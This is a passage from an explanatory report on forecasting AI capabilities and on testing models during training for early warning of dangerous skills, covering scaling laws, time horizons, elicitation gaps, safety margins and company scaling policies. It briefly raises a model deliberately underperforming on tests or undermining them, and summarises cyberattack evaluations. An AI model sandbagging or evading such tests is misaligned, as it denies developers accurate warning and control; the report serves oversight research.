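Wu and Lo fit separate curves to the easy and hard questions, average them and convert the result to accuracy. They fit the curves using only models from before the sharp rise, and on three tests this method predicted the later rise better than a single S-curve did. But they located the start of the rise by eye, after the fact, and chose flexible curves whose shapes matched the pattern they had seen. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a rise is coming would have to make these choices without having seen the pattern, and flexible curves can predict badly outside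 the range of the data they were fitted to.

### Getting information from other models

A forecaster can also use evidence from models that other people have trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected test scores for about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying measures of general ability accounted for most of the differences between the models' scores. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn computation into general ability, but general ability relates to a particular skill in much the same way across model families, so the researchers could fit one S-curve per skill to all the models together. They used weaker models to predict the performance of stronger ones on tasks thought to be emergent, and predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

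Pooling models fills the gaps between sizes that made the early charts of emergence hard to read, but it still requires some models that can do the task. Wu and Lo object that this study and similar ones usually fit the curve with models past the point where performance starts to rise included, so they don't really predict the rise.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model could do after good post-training. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models and, for each amount of pretraining computation, estimated a boundary that 98% of post-trained models score at or below. At 10²⁴ operations, this boundary was 54% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next few months.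 On four of six tests, the share of new models under the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, but on mathematics, new models kept exceeding it.

An error of 2 percentage points can mean twice as many exceptional models as expected, if 4% of models exceed the boundary instead of 2%. The check also covered only amounts of computation that earlier models had already covered, so it shows that the best results at a given scale were fairly stable for a few months on some tests, but not that the curve can predict a larger model's results. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise the boundary, and a forecaster would learn this only when models began to exceed the old one.

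The method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* is the most relevant to a developer in the middle of a run. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the later part of a run from the first fifth. The network receives the model's test scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, which contain more information than their average. The researchers trained the network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss.

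The forecaster also gives 80% ranges for its predictions, and these contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Some of its small errors come from tasks where scores varied little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs would have been wrong by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the forecaster. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters. A forecaster trained on ordinary learning curves has also had little chance to learn what comes before an unusual one.

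The methods differ greatly in how far ahead their authors have tested them:

| Method | Longest forecast tested | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding forecast | 1,000 times the computation | Small models that sometimes succeed |
| Fine-tuning small models | 4 times | Solved examples to train on |
| Hints, van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 times | Worked solutions, and for the longest forecast a stronger model |
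| Indicators from expert solutions, Patel and colleagues | 18 times | Worked solutions |
| Neural forecaster, Hu and colleagues | 5 times, from a fifth of a run to its end | Scores from early in the run |
| Capability boundaries, Zhang and colleagues | The same computation, a few months later | Scores for thousands of models |

Most of these methods need a worked solution, solved examples or a model that can sometimes do the task. A developer can often supply these for a cyberattack on a practice network, because someone built the network and knows a way in. Supplying them is much harder for an attack that no expert has thought of.

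### Time horizons

Forecasters can also ignore the details of training and extend the trend from one leading model to the next. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the tasks to models. If a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, however long the model itself takes.

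The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress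 at the current rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time as well.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model could appear to improve suddenly as its horizon passes through such a range, even if its underlying ability is growing steadily.

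Trends can also change pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only a little over half of the index's later gains. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another measure, based on machine-learning tasks in which models get five tries and no outside tools. It suggests that developers may have put little emphasis on such restricted conditions in recent reinforcement learning.

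A frontier trend can also combine changes at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. On this reading, each company had one speed-up, perhaps from starting large-scale reinforcement learning, and a forecaster who mistook these for two accelerations of the whole field would expect too much from the next one. The data for each company are sparse, but the distinction matters for early warning because a developer needs to forecast its own next model.

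### The fall in loss in 2026

Loss should be the easiest quantity to forecast, but OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2026 didn't follow a simple trend. Cotra and Denain place a break in the trend in February 2026, after which loss fell 7.1 times as fast as before. Pachocki, who published the figures, argues that tracking loss is essential to understanding progress in AI and that companies should use it as a shared measure for safety standards.

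A standard scaling law predicts that loss will fall by less each year if computation grows by the same factor every year. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the avoidable loss, if the developer uses that computation as well as possible. For loss to start falling seven times as fast, effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms and data) would have to go from growing 50% a year to growing about 18-fold a year, or from tripling each year to growing more than 2,000-fold.

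The slow growth before 2026 may be as important as the fast growth after it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. As support, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks others should have to do better. If it is right, much of the fast growth is catching up, and the new rate may not last.

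A scaling law doesn't account for changes in data and methods, which can add up to large gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small training runs. Models reached the same ability with 12.0 times less computation using newer data, and 3.7 times less using newer designs. Together, these changes reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 44, nearly halving it every year.

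Part of the break may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI used a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not be corrected for this. But that change came almost two years before the break, so it is unlikely to explain the steeper fall in 2026.

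Loss has been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

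The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but two broad measures of ability, Epoch's index and METR's own, stayed on trend. To explain the gap, METR researchers have suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stresses that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

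### An average, a date and a dangerous skill

A forecaster may want to predict how well the next model will do on average, when models will reach a certain level, or whether the next model will have a particular skill. Success at predicting one of these is only limited evidence of success at predicting the others.

Averages are the easiest to predict, because surprises in opposite directions partly cancel out. Dates are harder, because a small error in a growth rate builds up over time. If time horizons double every 4 months instead of every 3.6, they grow eightfold in a year instead of tenfold. After three years the forecasts differ by a factor of two, which is only about four months' progress. A break in the trend causes larger errors, and forecasters have usually recognised breaks only some time after they happened.

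ARC-AGI-3 shows that a steady average may reveal little about a single test. The benchmark consists of interactive, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%.

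At METR's rate of growth, time horizons would have increased less than fivefold over those eight months. Even someone who knew that trend exactly could not have predicted from it that ARC-AGI-3 scores would rise from almost zero to more than two thirds. The March scores were too close to zero to show a slope. Companies released several models in between, so the rise may still have been gradual from one model to the next. This is therefore better evidence that an ability can arrive quickly in calendar time than that it appears abruptly with scale.

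The set-up also made a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points more than with the standard one. A forecast of a model's ability therefore has to specify the tools and prompts people will use with it, and those may not exist yet.

The third question, about a particular skill, matters most for dangerous capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's chart of loss. This is too sweeping, given the results for coding and maths problems, but it describes the gap well. A developer may know roughly what loss its next model will have without knowing whether the model will be able to find an unknown flaw in a widely used program.

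Trends within one dangerous field are more useful than general ones, though they can change quickly too. *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits* cites an evaluator's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity task leading models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the same evaluator had estimated a doubling time about twice as long. The revision raised the expected growth in task length over the next year from about two and a half times to nearly six times. The newer figure is still an average over many practice tasks, and a particular attack might be much easier for one model than its length suggests.

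## What a test must do to give early warning

Forecasts predict a new model's capabilities from scaling laws or older models, without testing the new model. They are least reliable for particular dangerous skills, so a developer also has to test the model itself. A test gives early warning only if its result arrives while the model is still below the dangerous level and the developer still has time to respond. If the model has already reached that level, the test only detects the danger.

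Detecting a capability once a model has it is sometimes enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI companies, notes that people with few resources usually can't misuse a model until it is widely available. A developer can therefore deal with that risk close to release. The developer can't wait that long if the model might act dangerously by itself, undermine the tests, or be worth stealing to a well-equipped attacker.

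Five conditions have to hold for a test to give early warning:

1. A milder ability appears before the dangerous one.
2. The tests are sensitive enough to reveal it.
3. The testers draw out most of what the model can do.
4. They test often enough to catch the model between the two levels.
5. The developer has time to act before the model reaches the dangerous level.

### Precursor capabilities

Researchers use the term "precursor capability" for a milder ability that serves as a warning sign of a dangerous one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursors as smaller components that a model needs before it can have the dangerous ability. To attack a company's network, for example, a model has to find a flaw, exploit it and move from one machine to another. If a component really is necessary, it can't appear later than the ability that depends on it.

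A model's scores on the parts of a task can also rise well before it succeeds at the whole task, just as accuracy per token can rise while exact-match scores on long answers stay near zero. A tester who scores each step of an attack will therefore see progress long before one who scores only complete attacks.

A necessary component can also appear far too early to be a useful warning. Any model that can write a convincing fraudulent email can write fluent English, but nobody would treat fluent English as a sign of danger. Pistillo (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggests grading precursors by how close they are to the dangerous ability, and wants companies to report each one to a government AI safety institute as soon as their own tests find it. Grading would show a danger approaching in stages. But somebody has to judge how close each precursor is, and there is no record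 to check that judgement against if no model has yet shown the ability.

A graded test can work well in practice. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By June 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack. An all-or-nothing test would have given all seven earlier models a score of zero. Even so, an average of 9.8 steps made success look distant. The best single attempt, which reached 22 steps, was a better warning, since a real attacker can also try more than once.

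Tests of separate components can still miss a danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that narrowly fails every component test might pick up what it lacks from information in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker could combine two models, each of which can do what the other can't.

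### Three scenarios

Barnett and Thiergart describe one way precursor tests succeed and two ways they fail. Suppose a developer tests its latest model every three months and treats the ability to break into an undefended practice network as a precursor to breaking into a defended one.

- **Intended warning:** the model passes the undefended test in March and would not be able to break into a defended network until September. The developer has about six months to tighten security or change its plans.
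- **Tests too infrequent:** only six weeks separate the two abilities. The model has neither in March and both by June.
- **No warning period:** both abilities appear together, so the developer gets no warning however often it tests.

More frequent testing prevents the second scenario but not the third. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that the third could happen if some other factor produced both abilities, such as a training breakthrough or a better way of using existing models. They also note that better algorithms or post-training can move a model across the gap without any increase in computation. A developer that schedules tests only by computation used could therefore miss the change.

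They conclude that developers can't rely on precursors appearing first. This is correct, but it doesn't show how often precursors fail to appear. The clearest evidence of abrupt learning comes from small models doing narrow tasks, while AISI's scores on a long, composite task rose over several generations of models. The third scenario is therefore a real possibility for a narrow skill, but nobody has shown that it is usual for a broad one.

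### Gaps in the tests

Precursors are useful only if the tests cover them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far test results fall behind a system's true level of danger. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that a system always fails tests above its own level. It may also fail tests below that level, because tests are imperfect. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which the system passes a test:

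P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ s(u) du)

- y is the system's true level of danger, and x is any lower level.
- P(estimate ≤ x) is the probability that the tests reveal nothing above x.
- s(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. It is roughly the number of passes that testers can expect for each unit of danger.

If the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, the estimate soon settles at an average of about 1/k below the true level. Bova and colleagues call this shortfall the bias. They also calculate the lag, the time between a system crossing a danger threshold and the tests revealing it. In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. They compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive (k = 2 and k = 0.5 reproduce their results), then consider the case where testers have few tests for dangers above level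 6.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, sparse above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, sparse above | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The last row has a shorter lag than the second only because the average leaves out the 40% of cases in which the tests never reveal the crossing. When Bova and colleagues set the threshold above the level where tests become sparse, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%. Putting most of the effort into the highest levels doesn't solve the problem either, because testers then lose track of the system as its capabilities grow. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the system's current level and tests for more severe dangers.

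AISI has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. The longest of its narrow cybersecurity tasks would take a skilled person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks almost every time. These tasks could therefore show that the two models were very capable, but not measure the limits of their abilities.

In the mathematical model, tests never overestimate how dangerous a system is, so they can show that it has crossed a threshold only after it has. To get a warning beforehand, the developer has to act when tests show a lower level of danger. With k = 2, it would have to act on evidence of danger at level 3.5 to have a 95% chance of a warning by the time the system reaches level 5. With k = 0.5, even acting on the slightest sign of danger would give a warning only 92% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms, which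 become a bigger problem as the warning level drops.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers see a model do and what it could do with the best available prompts, tools and computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that when testers report a model's ability without saying how they elicited it, their claim is about their set-up rather than the model.

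The gap can be large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the model a better scaffold (the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work), the model exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them in several. A developer relying on the original score would have concluded that the model had hardly begun to acquire the skill.

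*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives a less extreme example. With a simple scaffold, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software problems in the SWE-Bench Verified test. With the best public scaffold, it fixed 62.2%. Part of this difference may come from tuning to the test, because the best scaffolds often include instructions written for that kind of problem.

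Building a good scaffold used to take skilled people. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Its average accuracy on four tests rose from about 49% to 76%, and all 57 runs with a scaffold did better than the model alone. The models that built the scaffolds never saw the final test questions, so they can't simply have written the answers into them. Scaffolds built this way could help testers close the elicitation gap with less skilled labor, but they would also help people trying to misuse a model.

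A model's score also depends heavily on how much computation it can use during the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens, let them summarise their earlier work when it became too long, and allowed them to submit repeated answers. Performance improved substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and some other fields, but much less on a set of medical conversations. Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets than older ones. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve.

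*More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this research, explains why a fixed token budget hides the most advanced abilities. The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour's work may need millions of tokens, and a week's work may need billions. A tight limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

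AISI also measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of cybersecurity task the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A tester using the smaller budget would have underestimated these models' time horizons by a factor of about seven.

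The right comparison depends on who might misuse the model. A criminal with little money may be unable to pay for 50 million tokens per attempt, while a government could afford far more. Barnett and Thiergart say that tests of misuse are reliable only if the testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Developers' testers have some advantages because they can use versions without safety training and fine-tune them on dangerous tasks. They lose much of this lead if an attacker steals the weights. Prices also fall, so an attacker with little money may be able to get much more out of the same model next year than today.

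A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which would make its score misleading even if the testers used good tools and a large budget.

### How far below the danger level to act

Testers can rarely close the elicitation gap completely, and the model may improve between tests. A developer therefore needs a safety margin, the distance between the test result that triggers action and the dangerous level. Suppose that:

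- D is the dangerous level of ability, and W is the measured level at which the developer acts.
- True ability doubles every d months.
- Tests take place every i months, and an effective response takes r months, including the time needed to finish the test and reach a decision.
- The tests understate ability by a factor of g.

In the worst case, a model scores just below W on one test, so its true ability is almost g × W. The developer does nothing until the next test, i months later, and needs another r months to respond. Ability must still be no higher than D at the end of that time, which gives:

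W ≤ D / (g × 2^((i + r)/d))

A reasonable value to try for d is 3.6 months, Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time for METR's time horizons. If tests run every three months, a response takes one month, and the tests elicit the model's full ability, then W, the highest safe warning line, is about 46% of D. If the tests understate ability by half, W falls to about 23% of D. The table gives W as a share of D for other schedules. Its last column uses the sevenfold gap that AISI found between small and large budgets.

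| Time between tests | Response time | No elicitation gap (g = 1) | g = 2 | g = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 68% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 46% | 23% | 7% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 26% | 13% | 4% |

If the dangerous level were a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer testing every three months would have to act at about 18.5 hours with perfect elicitation, at 9 hours with g = 2, and at less than 3 hours with g = 7. Better elicitation can therefore help more than more frequent tests. Reducing g from 7 to 2 raises the threshold for action by a factor of 3.5, while testing monthly instead of every three months raises it by a factor of about 1.5.

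If a developer sets the line low to allow for a sevenfold gap that turns out not to exist, its models will cross it about 14 months before they become dangerous. Managers who have already paused once for no apparent reason may be reluctant to pause again. Bova and colleagues list this kind of reaction among the barriers to effective testing: people dismiss an early warning as a false positive, particularly when a deadline is close, and then try to justify the dismissal.

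Developers can reduce the cost by using two lines. With g = 2 and a one-month response, a developer could test every three months while the measured level is below 23% of D, switch to monthly tests between 23% and 34%, and start its full response only above 34%. This gives the same protection as starting the full response at 23%, but delays it by up to two months.

The formula assumes that the developer knows the doubling time, d, but poor elicitation can distort the estimate of d too. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. With quarterly tests and a one-month response, the line would fall from 55% of D to 39%, even before any allowance for g.

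The doubling time also describes growth across successive released models, not within one training run, because METR (2026) plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A new model starts with random parameters and has to pass through every level its predecessors reached, so its ability must at times double much faster than every 3.6 months. Suppose ability doubles every two weeks during the last stage of training. With monthly tests, a response time of one week and perfect elicitation, the developer would have to act when ability reached about 18% of D. If the developer used the slower trend between released models instead, it would wait until ability reached nearly 80% of D.

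The formula does not help when ability jumps abruptly. If ability rises from 5% to 120% of D between two tests, a line at 23% gives no warning. The formula is therefore most useful for broad abilities that grow steadily, and for showing when a testing schedule is inadequate even under favourable assumptions.

### Testing an unfinished model

Testing during a training run means testing checkpoints, and early checkpoints represent the finished model poorly because they lack post-training. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a standard test may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning, and that testing models during training needs further research.

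In the formula, a missing stage of post-training makes g larger. The developer can narrow the gap by giving a copy of the checkpoint a short course of post-training and testing that copy. It could also compare the checkpoint's score with those of earlier models at the same stage, and assume that post-training will add about as much as it did before. That assumption is likely to fail when the post-training method changes, which is when a surprise is most likely. Checkpoints from late in post-training are much closer to the finished product, but by then the developer has less of the run left to change course.

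Even late checkpoints of a model can differ in important ways. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's large practice attacks, the 32-step one and another on an industrial control system. A careful test of one checkpoint can therefore go out of date before the developer finishes changing the model.

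Good elicitation at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity data include 71 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reached that limit, one round would use nearly 18 billion tokens, and weekly rounds over a six-month run would use about 460 billion. Actual use would be lower because an attempt stops when it succeeds, but these tasks cover only one kind of danger, and the estimate doesn't include the work of human testers.

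Testing also takes time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer tests of skills that experts think a user must have to cause serious harm can take up to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results are worrying. Unless the developer pauses the training run, the model will have trained further by the time the testers finish.

A developer can do less work by tracking a few leading indicators throughout the run, such as loss or scores on automated tests, and carrying out a full assessment only if one of them departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers have begun building dashboards for this purpose. It also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, since they may mean something is wrong with the test. Tracking indicators is probably the most practical way to test often, but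 it works only if the dangerous ability rises along with general ability. A narrow skill that barely affects the loss or a broad test score would not trigger a full assessment.

### Signals inside the network

If a model develops the internal mechanisms for an ability before it can use that ability, examining those mechanisms might give developers a warning that no test of its answers could. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews research on this possibility.

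The clearest example comes from small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Such a network first memorises its training examples and does little better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the method the trained network used and devised progress measures, numbers calculated from the network's internals that show how far the method has developed. They applied these measures to earlier checkpoints and found that the method had been forming gradually while accuracy on new examples was still flat.

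Barez and colleagues describe similar findings in language models. In one, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. In another, the mechanism for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was hardly growing.

Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers start with a finished model, find the mechanism behind an ability, then look for signs of it in saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that internal signals must be tested on predictions made in advance before they can be considered reliable. The same applies to the local learning coefficient, a more general measure of how much a network's parameters can change without raising its loss. It shifts at about the time of known stages in training, but researchers have matched the shifts to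 those stages only afterwards.

A warning signal identified in hindsight seems more reliable than it is. A network has so many measurable internal quantities that some will, by chance, have changed before any given improvement. Studies that start with an ability the model acquired also reveal little about false alarms, in which the same internal structure forms but the ability never follows. A developer deciding whether to interrupt an expensive run would need to know how common false alarms are.

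Progress measures are also harder to build for dangerous abilities, because researchers usually need a model that already has the ability, and when a new ability first appears, no earlier model has it. They could instead study a milder ability in an existing model and look for the same internal mechanisms in its successor. That might work if the dangerous ability uses more of the same mechanisms, but the grokking results don't show that it does. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings from those small networks apply to large-scale pretraining.

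Memorisation is the clearest case of researchers trying to predict what a model will do. Biderman and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, used smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run to forecast whether a large model would memorise specific passages of its training text. They argued that missing a memorised passage is worse than a false alarm, because the developer then trains a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. Missing a dangerous ability would also be serious, but a false alarm late in a large run would waste more than a cheap trial run.

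Barez and colleagues also outline how a developer could use such signals during training. The developer would choose an acceptable range for an internal measure or a test score beforehand, monitor it at each checkpoint, and intervene if the model left that range, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the training data. It would then test again to make sure the ability had not come back. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at large scale.

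## Company rules for testing during training

Within a year of the two 2023 papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published rules that called for tests during training as well as before release. ARC Evals, now called METR, helped Anthropic write the first of these policies, published in September 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals published a general outline for such policies a few days later, and OpenAI's policy of December 2023 has a similar structure. Seb Farquhar, who co-wrote one of the 2023 papers with Toby Shevlane, helped develop Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024. The framework's developers also thanked Shevlane and Joslyn Barnhart, who co-wrote the other paper with Anderljung.

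At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published one by March 2025. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026.

### The first test intervals

All three companies tied their tests to growth in effective compute, which Anthropic (2023) planned to track through measures such as loss on a test set. If a company doubles its computation and makes its training method twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. Better fine-tuning and tools can also make an existing model more capable, so Anthropic and Google also limited the time between tests.

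| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute that called for new tests | 4 times | More than 2 times | 6 times |
| Other trigger | Every 3 months | A major algorithmic breakthrough | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety margin below the dangerous level | 6 times | No figure | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

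Some companies committed more firmly than others. Anthropic wrote that it would run the tests, while Google was only "aiming" to. OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including on checkpoints, and gave the twofold increase as one occasion for testing.

Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, because developers use part of any extra computation to train on more data. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's fourfold increase corresponds to a model about twice as large.

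These multiples leave long gaps late in a run. Suppose a six-month run produces a model with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested, and effective compute rises in proportion to the time spent training. The rules would then call for these tests:

- **OpenAI (2 times):** after about 3, 6.5 and 13 weeks, and at the end.
- **Anthropic (4 times):** after about 6.5 weeks, and at the end.
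- **Google (6 times):** after just under 10 weeks, and then whenever Google tests the finished model.

Under the fourfold rule, three quarters of this run takes place between the mid-run test and the final test. Anthropic's three-month rule could add another test in between, although it was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

The margins determine how much time a company has after a test. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In the worst case, the last model tested was barely too weak to trigger the warning. The new run would then reach the dangerous level at just over six times that model's effective compute, after about 10 weeks. The test at 6.5 weeks would leave a little over three weeks to finish testing and respond. That is enough time for closer tests of risky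 skills, which take up to a couple of weeks according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic made the margin larger than the interval between its tests so that training could continue during this work.

Google set its minimum margin equal to the interval between its tests. In the same example, its test would come just as the model reached the dangerous level, so it would detect the danger but give no advance warning. Google could avoid this by making its tests trigger earlier than the minimum margin requires.

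OpenAI used forecasts instead of a fixed margin. If it expected a model to reach "high" risk, it had to strengthen its security by the time the model got there. If it forecast "critical" risk, it could not continue developing the model's capabilities without sufficient safeguards. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique. New estimates show that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity when its training ends, within six months, and the company stops developing it until safeguards are in place. A correct forecast gives more warning than a fixed margin, but forecasts are least reliable for particular dangerous skills. OpenAI's shorter test interval would partly make up for this unreliability.

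It is hard to judge whether a sixfold margin was large enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) roughly estimates that leading models' effective compute, counting post-training, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a sixfold margin equals about six months of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple in six months. AISI found a much larger gap, sevenfold, between testing with small and large token budgets, so poor elicitation alone could use up the whole margin.

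In 2023, Anthropic tried to keep tests during training from understating a model's ability. It promised to use close to its best elicitation methods and to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them. It also counted a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1% of the original training would make it so. The company acknowledged that these tests might still understate a model's ability and expected to change its procedures as it learned more.

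The 2023 policy also set out what would happen after a warning. If Anthropic already had the security measures that the next level of danger required, it could apply them and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause the run and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training could not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

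### Longer intervals and cheaper tests

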